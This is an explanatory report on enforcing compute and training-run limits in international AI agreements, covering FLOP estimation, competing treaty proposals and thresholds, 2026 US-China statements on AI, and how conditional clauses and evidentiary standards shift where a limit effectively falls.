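# Enforcing limits on compute and training in international AI agreements

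## What a compute limit is and where the proposals stand

A compute limit is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computing power, or "compute". A company can set such a limit for itself, and a government can impose one on the companies in its territory. A limit between states is harder to enforce because no court or police force can make governments comply, so each state has to rely on what it can find out about the others and what it can do to them. As of early December 2026, no published international agreement contains a compute limit. There are proposals, some with full treaty text, and whether any of them would hold depends first on how companies build AI models.

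### Training, chips and compute

Today's leading models are neural networks, very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer first sets these numbers in a long phase called pre-training. Software feeds the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts each next token. The software measures the error, calculates what small change to each parameter would have reduced it, and makes those changes, repeating the process over trillions of tokens. In post-training, the developer refines the model with smaller sets of examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference.

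Engineers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For pre-training there is a good rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce the guess and about four more to work out the corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1 model of 2024 is a convenient example because Meta described it in unusual detail, though several later models used far more compute. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

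How long that takes depends on the speed of the chips, which engineers measure in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The H100, a chip Nvidia designed for AI work, can do about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training, and reaches perhaps 40% of that in a real run. A single H100 would therefore need about 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, which cuts the time to roughly ten weeks. One chip also couldn't hold the model, because the parameters alone take up some 800 gigabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The chips must split the model between them and exchange results at every step over very fast links, so large training runs have mostly taken place in big clusters. Such clusters are hard to overlook, since 16,000 H100s draw about 11 megawatts, not counting cooling.

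For inference, the same model uses under 10^15 FLOP to produce a thousand-token answer, which takes one H100 less than a second at full speed. The training run used as much compute as nearly fifty billion such answers. But the chips that train a model can also serve it to customers, so counting the chips in a building isn't enough to tell which they are doing.

Compute is easier to limit than data and algorithms, which AI developers also need. Anyone can copy a dataset or a training method at almost no cost, and a treaty that forbade people to know a method would be very hard to police. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can stop at a border. Few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, produces. *Computing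 Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes this case at length, and most later proposals build on it.

The argument from concentration is weaker than it was. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 20 November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that the United States still licenses for sale to them, because China is trying to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was "probably many years behind" (Cyprus Mail, *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’*, 2026). Bessent has an interest in that estimate, since it makes his government's export controls look effective. Even if he is right, a limit meant to last for decades cannot depend on one supply chain continuing to supply everyone. Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do, which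 is what people worry about, and better methods let developers reach a given ability with fewer FLOP.

### What it takes to enforce a limit

Much disagreement about compute limits comes from people using "enforceable" to mean different things. Here a limit counts as enforceable if it passes three tests.

- **Detection.** If a party breaks the limit, the others can find out.
- **Timely proof.** They can show it, to whoever has to decide on a response, while a response can still make a difference.
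- **Cost.** The response takes more from the violator than the breach gave it.

A limit can pass one of these tests and fail the next. For example, satellites might show a large new data centre drawing power day and night. The other parties would have detected the site, but if the operator said it was serving customers, the images could not show whether that was true. Inspectors might be able to find out in sixty days. That is soon enough to catch a training run the size of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips, but too late if the violator has 100,000 chips, because at the same efficiency the run takes eleven days. Proof is timely if it arrives within the breakout time, which is the time from the decision to break the limit to the finished model.

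A government considering cheating has to weigh how likely a response is as well as how much it would hurt. If the response would cause it a loss of L and comes with probability q, the threat deters only when q × L exceeds the gain from cheating. Severe penalties therefore do little if nobody expects them to be applied. If the gain is a decisive military or economic lead, as some people on both sides of the Pacific believe, it is not obvious that any penalty short of war is large enough.

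### Flat caps and conditional clauses

The simplest limit is a flat cap, such as "No party shall permit the training of a model with more than 10^25 FLOP." (The number is only for illustration.) A conditional restraint clause forbids the same act unless or until a condition is met. For example, the cap above could continue "until a joint panel has certified that the developer can keep the model under control." The trigger is the fact that brings the restraint into force or lifts it, in this case the panel's certification.

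Drafters like the conditional form because it requires a government to give up less, since the prohibition may end, and gives developers a reason to produce the evidence that would end it. But it also gives the parties more to dispute. A flat cap requires inspectors to establish one quantity, while the conditional clause also requires someone to judge whether a developer can control a model. Experts disagree on that question, and every party that wants to go ahead has a reason to say the developer can.

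An agreement can also set conditions on how parties respond to a suspected violation, such as "No party shall suspend its obligations unless inspectors have found a clear breach." This condition protects a compliant party from a false alarm, but it also allows a would-be violator to break the agreement without triggering a suspension, as long as the breach is not clear.

### Who asks for limits and who objects

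The most far-reaching proposals seek to prevent superintelligence, which in this literature means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so the term may have that broader meaning in official American texts.) Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, have drafted an international agreement with numerical limits on training. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes preventing anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, partly by limiting compute. Staff of AI laboratories have asked for restraint since at least March 2023, when research scientists at DeepMind were among the signers of an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A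 US bill would ban superintelligence. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress should pass a ban and also "pause advanced AI development with urgency".

Heads of laboratories have asked for milder measures. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* lists his proposals as independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among developers on safety standards, and more international cooperation. He argued for a manageable pace and against a complete halt. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November that warned of humanity losing control of superintelligence and called for leaving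 the "default path". In VOA's account, he asked researchers to act differently but proposed no limit on training.

In a call with Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, President Trump said that the United States must beat China in AI and called warnings about the technology a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Beijing's response at about the same time was more guarded. Asked about the calls for a slowdown, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and he urged its "open and inclusive development", according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Read strictly, this is a complaint about how the Americans were talking. Guo neither supported a limit nor said that China would refuse one. Mint, drawing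 on Bloomberg, adds that senior figures in China's AI industry have generally not argued for slowing down on safety grounds. However, China's cyberspace regulator has issued a framework warning that AI progress could outrun human control.

Amodei had paired his call with a demand for tighter controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China, and the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", NDTV Profit reported. The criticism has some force against the two measures combined, because China would have to accept its present place in the race and help enforce a cap on both countries while export controls restricted only China. The criticism is much weaker against a cap alone, because a limit near the largest training run anyone can manage would first stop whoever is ahead.

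### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 before December, and AI became more prominent in their talks. After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel would be useful to a future limit because a government that suspects a breach needs somewhere to raise it before acting, but it does not help either government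 detect a breach.

American officials quickly stated limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the prepared text, which the Treasury released the same day. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them, and to set up the direct channel for serious incidents. These plans all concern models that are already trained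 or about to be released. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) noted that two Chinese ministries objected. The rule is unilateral, but to apply it the department will need to know who is renting which chips, and inspectors under a training limit would need much the same information.

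Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the time of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Global Times, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but said that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching. A day later, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when the governments would negotiate them.

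These statements are easier to reconcile than they look, because Trump and Kratsios both object to global rules, and an arrangement between two governments would not be global. If there is any opening for a limit on training, it is probably in such an arrangement. But "guardrails" could just as easily mean a hotline or shared testing methods as a limit. Bessent also said, on the same day as Trump's announcement, that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, which is hard to reconcile with a cap that would stop them first.

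The one substantive commitment from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA found that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments have yet to settle which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough, so there is no agreed definition of a violation to detect. As it stands, the understanding fails the detection test.

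It also shows that the two leaders can agree on something and leave it out of the published record. They could therefore have an unpublished understanding about training, though neither government has said anything to suggest that they do.

The most specific recent US commitments are domestic. On 3 December administration officials met six companies that have signed a White House accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones the White House announced limits how much compute a company may use. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, the next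 opportunity to put the joint guardrails in writing.

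## Choosing what to limit and where to set the number

A treaty can only cap what inspectors can measure, and the cap is only useful if that quantity is related to danger. Meeting both requirements is hard because the quantities that are easiest to measure tend to be the weakest indicators of what a model can do.

### What a treaty could cap

Most drafts cap the total FLOP of a training run. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the usual reasons. A developer can estimate the total before the run begins, so it is hard to exceed the cap by accident, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, though the relation is loose. Researchers know much less about what compute adds in post-training or inference than in pre-training.

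A cap on new training runs does not cover models that already exist, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, sets a separate limit on post-training. It counts between 50 and 100 models that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these, so no treaty could take them back. The draft lets people go on using them but forbids large amounts of further training. This would prevent large-scale reinforcement learning on an old model, but people could still get better results from the same parameters, for example with better prompts or more computing time per question. Post-training is also hard to measure. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time producing attempts, which is inference, so an inspector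 who counted only the adjustments to the parameters could miss most of the work and would do better to use records of total chip time.

Cluster speed, in FLOP/s, is easier to check, because an inspector can multiply the number of chips by their rated speed without knowing what the chips are doing. A speed limit slows a forbidden training run but does not prevent it. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. By their calculation, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that memory speed and the links between chips also affect what a cluster can train, but they think these measures are too complicated to serve as the trigger for a pause.

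The crudest option is to cap the number of chips in one place. Inspectors can count them on site, but newer chips are faster, so a fixed cap allows more compute each year. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting in H100-equivalents. They treat chips as being in one place if they are on the same site, joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or networked to work together from any location, since developers can spread training over many sites.

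MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but testers can find out what a model can do only after someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Small experiments can predict a larger model's perplexity, a measure of how well it guesses text, but not whether it will be able to do AI research. Testers can also fail to draw out what a model can do, and a developer subject to a capability cap would have a strong incentive to let them fail.

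Training FLOP is probably the least bad quantity to cap, and a supporting limit on undeclared clusters would make secret training runs slow.

### Estimating a run's FLOP

Inspectors can estimate a run's size from the design of the model, with the formula of six operations per parameter per token. They can also estimate it from the hardware:

total FLOP ≈ chips × speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips reach in practice. For Llama 3.1, the design formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported that training took about 30.8 million H100-hours, or 1.1 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth more than the design formula gives. The reported hours probably include restarts and some work outside the main run.

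The two estimates agree well, but Meta supplied the figures for both. An inspector with only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilisation. A plausible range of 30% to 50% gives between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 is rated twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so if the developer might have trained with them, the top of the range doubles to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the bottom.

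The design formula can produce larger errors. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the smaller parameter count, but an inspector who used the larger one would get 6 × 10^25, about eighteen times as much. The token count also comes only from the developer's records, which the developer can falsify. Making both estimates is therefore worthwhile, because a developer who understated the tokens would also have to explain what the chips did with the remaining hours.

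If inspectors can estimate a training run's compute only to within a factor of 1.5, they could not prove that a run of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP broke a cap of 10^24. A drafter can allow for this by setting the cap somewhat below the level the parties want to prevent.

### The numbers proposed so far

The proposed limits differ by a factor of up to ten thousand. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early treaty text with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) uses a cap of 10^27 FLOP as an illustration. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two schemes, one by Bilge and one by Miotti and Wasil, in which only a joint international laboratory could develop models above the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite figures from regulatory proposals as examples but do not commit to a number.

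| Proposal | Forbidden | Allowed under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Runs above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP |
| Miotti | Models above 10^24 FLOP | Models between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP |
| Bilge | Models above 10^23 FLOP, outside a joint laboratory | Models above 10^23 FLOP, inside it |
| Miotti and Wasil | Models above 10^24 FLOP, outside a joint laboratory | Models above 10^24 FLOP, inside it |
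| Al Ramiah and colleagues (examples only) | No figure of their own | Runs above 10^25 FLOP; clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | Runs above 10^27 FLOP; inference above 10^20 FLOP/s | Runs above 10^25 FLOP, which developers must register |

Proposals with the same compute threshold can impose different rules. Miotti's text forbids possessing and using models above 10^24 FLOP as well as developing them, so governments would have to withdraw models that Scher and colleagues would leave in service. He also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rule for converting other formats. Developers now do most training with 16-bit or shorter numbers, so, read literally, his definition would exclude most of a modern training run. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either the operations in the format used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains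 nothing by switching to shorter numbers.

Scher and colleagues would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, and Aguirre would cap it at 10^27. Llama 3.1 took 38 times as much compute as the lower cap allows and less than 4% of what the higher one allows. The choice of cap also affects breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to exceed it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take more than nine months to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only seven hours to reach 10^24. A low cap stops progress earlier, but inspectors have to notice a breach almost immediately as long as large clusters remain in service.

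The choice depends partly on where the drafter wants the threshold to fall relative to existing models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classed 10^24 FLOP as below the frontier at the time, 10^25 as at the frontier and 10^26 as above it. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily. Models at the frontier may already have dangerous capabilities, and models above it may have new ones that are hard to predict.

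### Why MIRI chose 10^24, and what it is betting on

MIRI starts by admitting that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or even a system that can do AI research by itself. Developers have "scaling laws" that relate the compute used in pre-training to the model's error in predicting text. But these laws assume fixed algorithms and data, and both have been improving quickly. They are also little help in predicting what a model will be able to do.

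Given that ignorance, MIRI argues for caution. It thinks the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but may have been close, since companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore set the limit somewhat below the compute used to train strong open models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP). Training at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time the same compute would produce a better model.

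The monitoring threshold has a more practical basis. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week if they ran in 8-bit precision at 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Hobbyists are unlikely to train at that scale by mistake, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. A higher threshold would be easier to monitor, since 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24. MIRI gave this little weight and concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips.

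The paper also acknowledges that its limit would be a "gamble". The gamble is that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that any illegal research done afterwards will not make 10^22 FLOP enough.

The best evidence for the first bet is that developers had trained dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP by 2025 and none was a superintelligence. This is only partly reassuring, because someone with better methods might get more out of the same compute. The bet also extends beyond the headline limit, because the draft would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training on any model that predates the agreement. The parties would therefore be relying on the strongest existing model staying safe after that much further training. Until the agreement comes into force, developers can keep adding exempt models.

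The opposite objection is that 10^24 is far too low. MIRI accepts that a needlessly strict limit would give up a great deal of value. A government that does not share MIRI's estimate of the danger has little reason to accept a cap that its companies exceeded years ago, and would find a limit like Aguirre's much easier to accept.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed number

If training methods become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP achieves what would have taken C × g^t FLOP at the start. A tenfold efficiency gain takes log 10 / log g years.

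Estimates of g vary widely. Scher and colleagues use about 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and others. Epoch AI, a research institute, has put it at about 6, and one MIRI researcher has put it between 16 and 60.

| Yearly gain | Time until 10^24 FLOP does what 10^25 does today | Time until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 does today |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
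| 16× | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The right-hand column is more worrying for the MIRI draft. Even at the slowest rate, an ability that today needs a training run at the prohibition line would, in little more than four years, need only a run too small to require declaration. Sixteen chips could finish that run in about a week. Governments could lower the cluster limit too, but to keep pace with a threefold yearly gain it would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

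Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of progress at the slow rate, and no schedule could have allowed for it.

For these reasons, the MIRI draft bans much research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. Without such a ban, a fixed cap delays a given ability but does not prevent it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that even a cap below the compute developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. That may overstate how fast the improvement would continue. All the estimates come from a period when developers had more compute for experiments each year, and a cap would give them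 less opportunity to test new methods at scale. Nobody knows how much this would slow them down.

Technical progress eroding a limit is a bigger problem for a drafter than imprecise measurement. If progress brings a threefold gain each year, an inspector's error of a factor of 1.5 equals less than five months of progress.

### Who may change the number

A threshold for domestic regulation can reasonably rise over time, but a cap meant to hold AI capabilities steady has to fall. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that governments would raise over time so that it covers only a few of the most advanced systems. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers thresholds tied to the largest model so far, such as one that covers every model within a factor of ten of it. Such a rule helps a regulator decide whom to supervise,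 but it would be useless as a cap because each new record would raise the limit.

Miotti's treaty would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the limit, and would eventually hand the job to an international agency. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the limit would become three times looser between annual reviews. The MIRI draft allows faster changes. The director of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and act by consensus, so either country could restore the old threshold by withholding its approval.

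A thirty-day reduction is useful in an emergency, but a lasting one would need the consent of the government whose companies would lose most. One remedy would be to reverse the default so that the cap falls by a factor of three each year unless both countries agree to hold it. The rate could still be wrong. If methods were improving sixfold a year, the cap would in effect become twice as loose each year despite the cuts.

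Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold based on test results. An expert panel would track a broad set of capability tests and revise the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. They cite the EU's AI Act as a precedent for quick updates, since the European Commission can change its compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval. They also propose a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. A larger problem is that the panel can react only to models it knows about, and a country that found a much more efficient method would benefit from hiding it.

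### What counts towards the total

Developers rarely make a model in a single uninterrupted computation, so a draft also has to say which operations belong to it.

In the simplest case, a split run, a developer could stop just below the limit, save the parameters and begin a "new" run from them. The MIRI draft defines a training run broadly, as any process that optimises a model's parameters, but it has no explicit rule for adding successive runs together. A hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each, none of which the developer would have to declare, add up to almost 10^24 FLOP. The remedy is to count FLOP cumulatively, so that the total for any saved copy of the parameters includes all the training that produced it.

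Aguirre works out such a rule, which would count every computation that could have affected the model, including the preparation of its data. If a developer fine-tunes an existing model by training it further, the new computation is added to the original model's total. Applied strictly, this would forbid even the smallest change to a model that was already over the cap. A separate post-training allowance, like the one in the MIRI draft, avoids this, but it needs its own running total, or developers could use it repeatedly.

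Distillation and synthetic data are harder cases. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the student has 8 billion parameters and learns from a trillion tokens, all generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per teacher parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

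If only its own training counted, the student would need approval under the MIRI limits but would be well below the cap. Adding the compute used to generate the synthetic data would bring its total to 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap. Aguirre's rule would also count the compute used to train the teacher, which would put the student at 39 times the cap.

If inference does not count, developers can move most of their compute out of the total by using one model to generate training data for another. But Aguirre's rule may count too much. The web is now full of text written by large models, and a new model trained on it could have their compute added to its total. He would stop tracing inputs back where a human has made a "significant change" to them, which an inspector would find very hard to judge across a trillion tokens. A workable draft would probably count the compute a developer uses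 to generate data for a run and leave out the compute used to train any teacher model that predates the agreement. Inspectors would have some evidence to check, since the MIRI draft requires a developer to give them access to the training data before any run above 10^22 FLOP.

An agreement also needs a rule for failed experiments. Aguirre does not count discarded trials. Under that rule, a developer could train ten models at the limit, keep the best and count only that one, despite having learned a good deal from the other nine.

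### Limiting the developer instead of the run

Some proposals avoid these problems by basing thresholds on a developer's total activity. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that regulation might apply to any company whose yearly spending on research or compute passes a certain amount. A treaty that capped yearly compute for development would count both split runs and discarded trials, though inspectors would still have to separate compute used for development from compute used to serve customers.

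*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, deals directly with the use of compute. It proposes four ways for the US government to control when companies reach a given level of capability.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on inference for outside users. A looser version would require, for example, 70% for outside users and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else, including training stronger models. Auditors inside the companies would check how the compute was divided. They would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results. The government would measure capabilities, perhaps with an index that combines many benchmarks,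 and adjust the required shares if progress was too fast.

Another option would restrict the AI that companies use to automate their own research, perhaps to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last option would cap risk directly, for example at less than 1% existential risk per month, as judged by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best regime in principle but admit that such judgments are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them. A limit of 1% a month would also still allow a risk of about 11% over a year, and Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

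The group would introduce the options roughly in that order, choosing either the compute shares or the restriction on automated research. It regards them as promising for international use with some changes. Between rival states, the compute shares have a weakness that a FLOP cap does not, because 5% of a company's chips provides more compute as its stock grows. A company with a million H100s could train on 50,000 of them and, at 40% utilisation, pass 10^24 FLOP in about fourteen hours. Auditors would also need deep access to the company's internal work. A government may grant that access to its own regulator but refuse it to inspectors from a rival power.

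## Wording a condition that can be applied

Once drafters have settled on a number, they have to decide what happens when the parties disagree. A conditional clause has to specify who must prove what, to whom, and by when, and what the developer may do while the evidence is in dispute. Drafters tend to neglect this last point, although it often determines the outcome.

### Four forms of conditional clause

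The strictest form forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. The best-known example is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The default is clear, since the prohibition continues for as long as scientists disagree. But the Statement does not specify who decides whether a consensus exists or whose public has to agree. If a survey found 70% of researchers satisfied, governments could disagree about whether that was a broad consensus. These gaps matter little in a short public appeal, but a treaty would need a named body to decide, a voting rule, and a measurable limit such as a FLOP cap.

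A definition can contain the same kind of condition. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do it. Someone would still have to show that a given system is too powerful, or that it isn't, even though the proposal looks like a flat ban.

The opposite form allows an activity until someone shows that it is dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that mostly takes this form. A network of national AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models, would set a compute threshold. The institutes would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private firms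 could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure that its development paused.

This proposal is inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But development pauses only if the institutes find that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on them. Suppose an institute tests a model for two months and is neither convinced that it is safe nor able to demonstrate a danger. The developer should stop under the first provision but may continue under the second. This would probably be a common result with today's tests. One more sentence would resolve the conflict: "If the institute has not certified the model within 30 days of an audit, development shall pause."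 Drafters who prefer the other default could replace "shall pause" with "may continue."

Another problem with the treaty is that each institute may be able to test in depth only the models built in its own country, so the institutes would need to accept each other's results. China, for example, would have to accept an American institute's judgment of whether American models were safe.

A third form binds each party only while the others comply. On this basis, many states joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. France, for example, declared that it would no longer be bound towards any enemy state whose forces or allies broke the ban. Anthropic moved in this direction in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause regardless of its competitors. In a compute agreement, the sentence might be "This limit binds each party for as long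 as the other observes it." A party could then release itself by alleging that the other has cheated, without having to convince anyone else. A gas attack usually leaves evidence on the battlefield, but a secret training run is easy to suspect and hard to confirm, so an honest mistake or an invented accusation could end the agreement.

The last form forbids a response unless a breach is clear. Under a related rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can cite the other side's violation as grounds for suspending a two-state treaty only if the breach is "material". "Material" refers to how serious the breach is and "clear" to the strength of the evidence, so a drafter who wants both tests has to include both. A run that inspectors had measured precisely at 1.05 times the cap would be a clear breach but probably not a material one, while a suspected run at ten times the cap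 would be material but not clear.

| Form | Who must prove what | To whom | By when | While the evidence is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden until shown safe (Statement on Superintelligence) | Would-be developers: that it is safe and the public wants it | Scientists and the public, with no named body | No deadline | The prohibition continues |
| Allowed until shown dangerous (Conditional AI Safety Treaty) | Institutes: that the risk is unacceptable | The states that must order the pause | At audits, with no deadline for a decision | Unclear, but training probably continues |
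| Binding only while others comply (Geneva Protocol declarations) | The party seeking release: that another party broke the rule | Nobody but itself | No deadline | Each party decides for itself |
| No response unless a breach is clear | The accuser: that the breach is clear | Inspectors or a panel, if the treaty names one | In time to matter, so before the run ends | Nobody may respond, and the run can finish |

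### What "clearly" does to a limit

Words such as "clear" and "clearly" move the limit, though they seem harmless. Calculating how far requires some assumptions, and the numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose inspectors estimate a run's FLOP with a log-normal error, which means that the natural logarithm of their estimate is scattered around the true value in a bell curve. Let the standard deviation be 0.3, so that a typical estimate is too high or too low by about a third. Suppose also that "clearly" means 95% confidence, in the sense that a developer exactly at the limit should have only a 5% chance of a false accusation. In a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. Inspectors can therefore call a breach clear only if

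measured FLOP > limit × e^(1.645 × 0.3) ≈ 1.64 × limit

With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the inspectors would have to measure at least 1.64 × 10^24 FLOP. They would still miss a run that was truly that large half the time, because half of all estimates come out below the true value. For them to catch a run 95% of the time, its true size has to be another factor of 1.64 higher, about 2.7 times the limit.

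If the developer must instead clearly prove compliance, the measured value has to be below the limit divided by the same factor of 1.64, which is about 0.61 of the limit. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of passing would have to keep the run to about 0.37 of the limit.

| True size of the run | Chance that inspectors can clearly prove a breach | Chance that the developer can clearly prove compliance |
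|---|---|---|
| 0.37 × limit | Almost none | 95% |
| 0.61 × limit | Less than 0.1% | 50% |
| 1.0 × limit | 5% | 5% |
| 1.3 × limit | 22% | Less than 1% |
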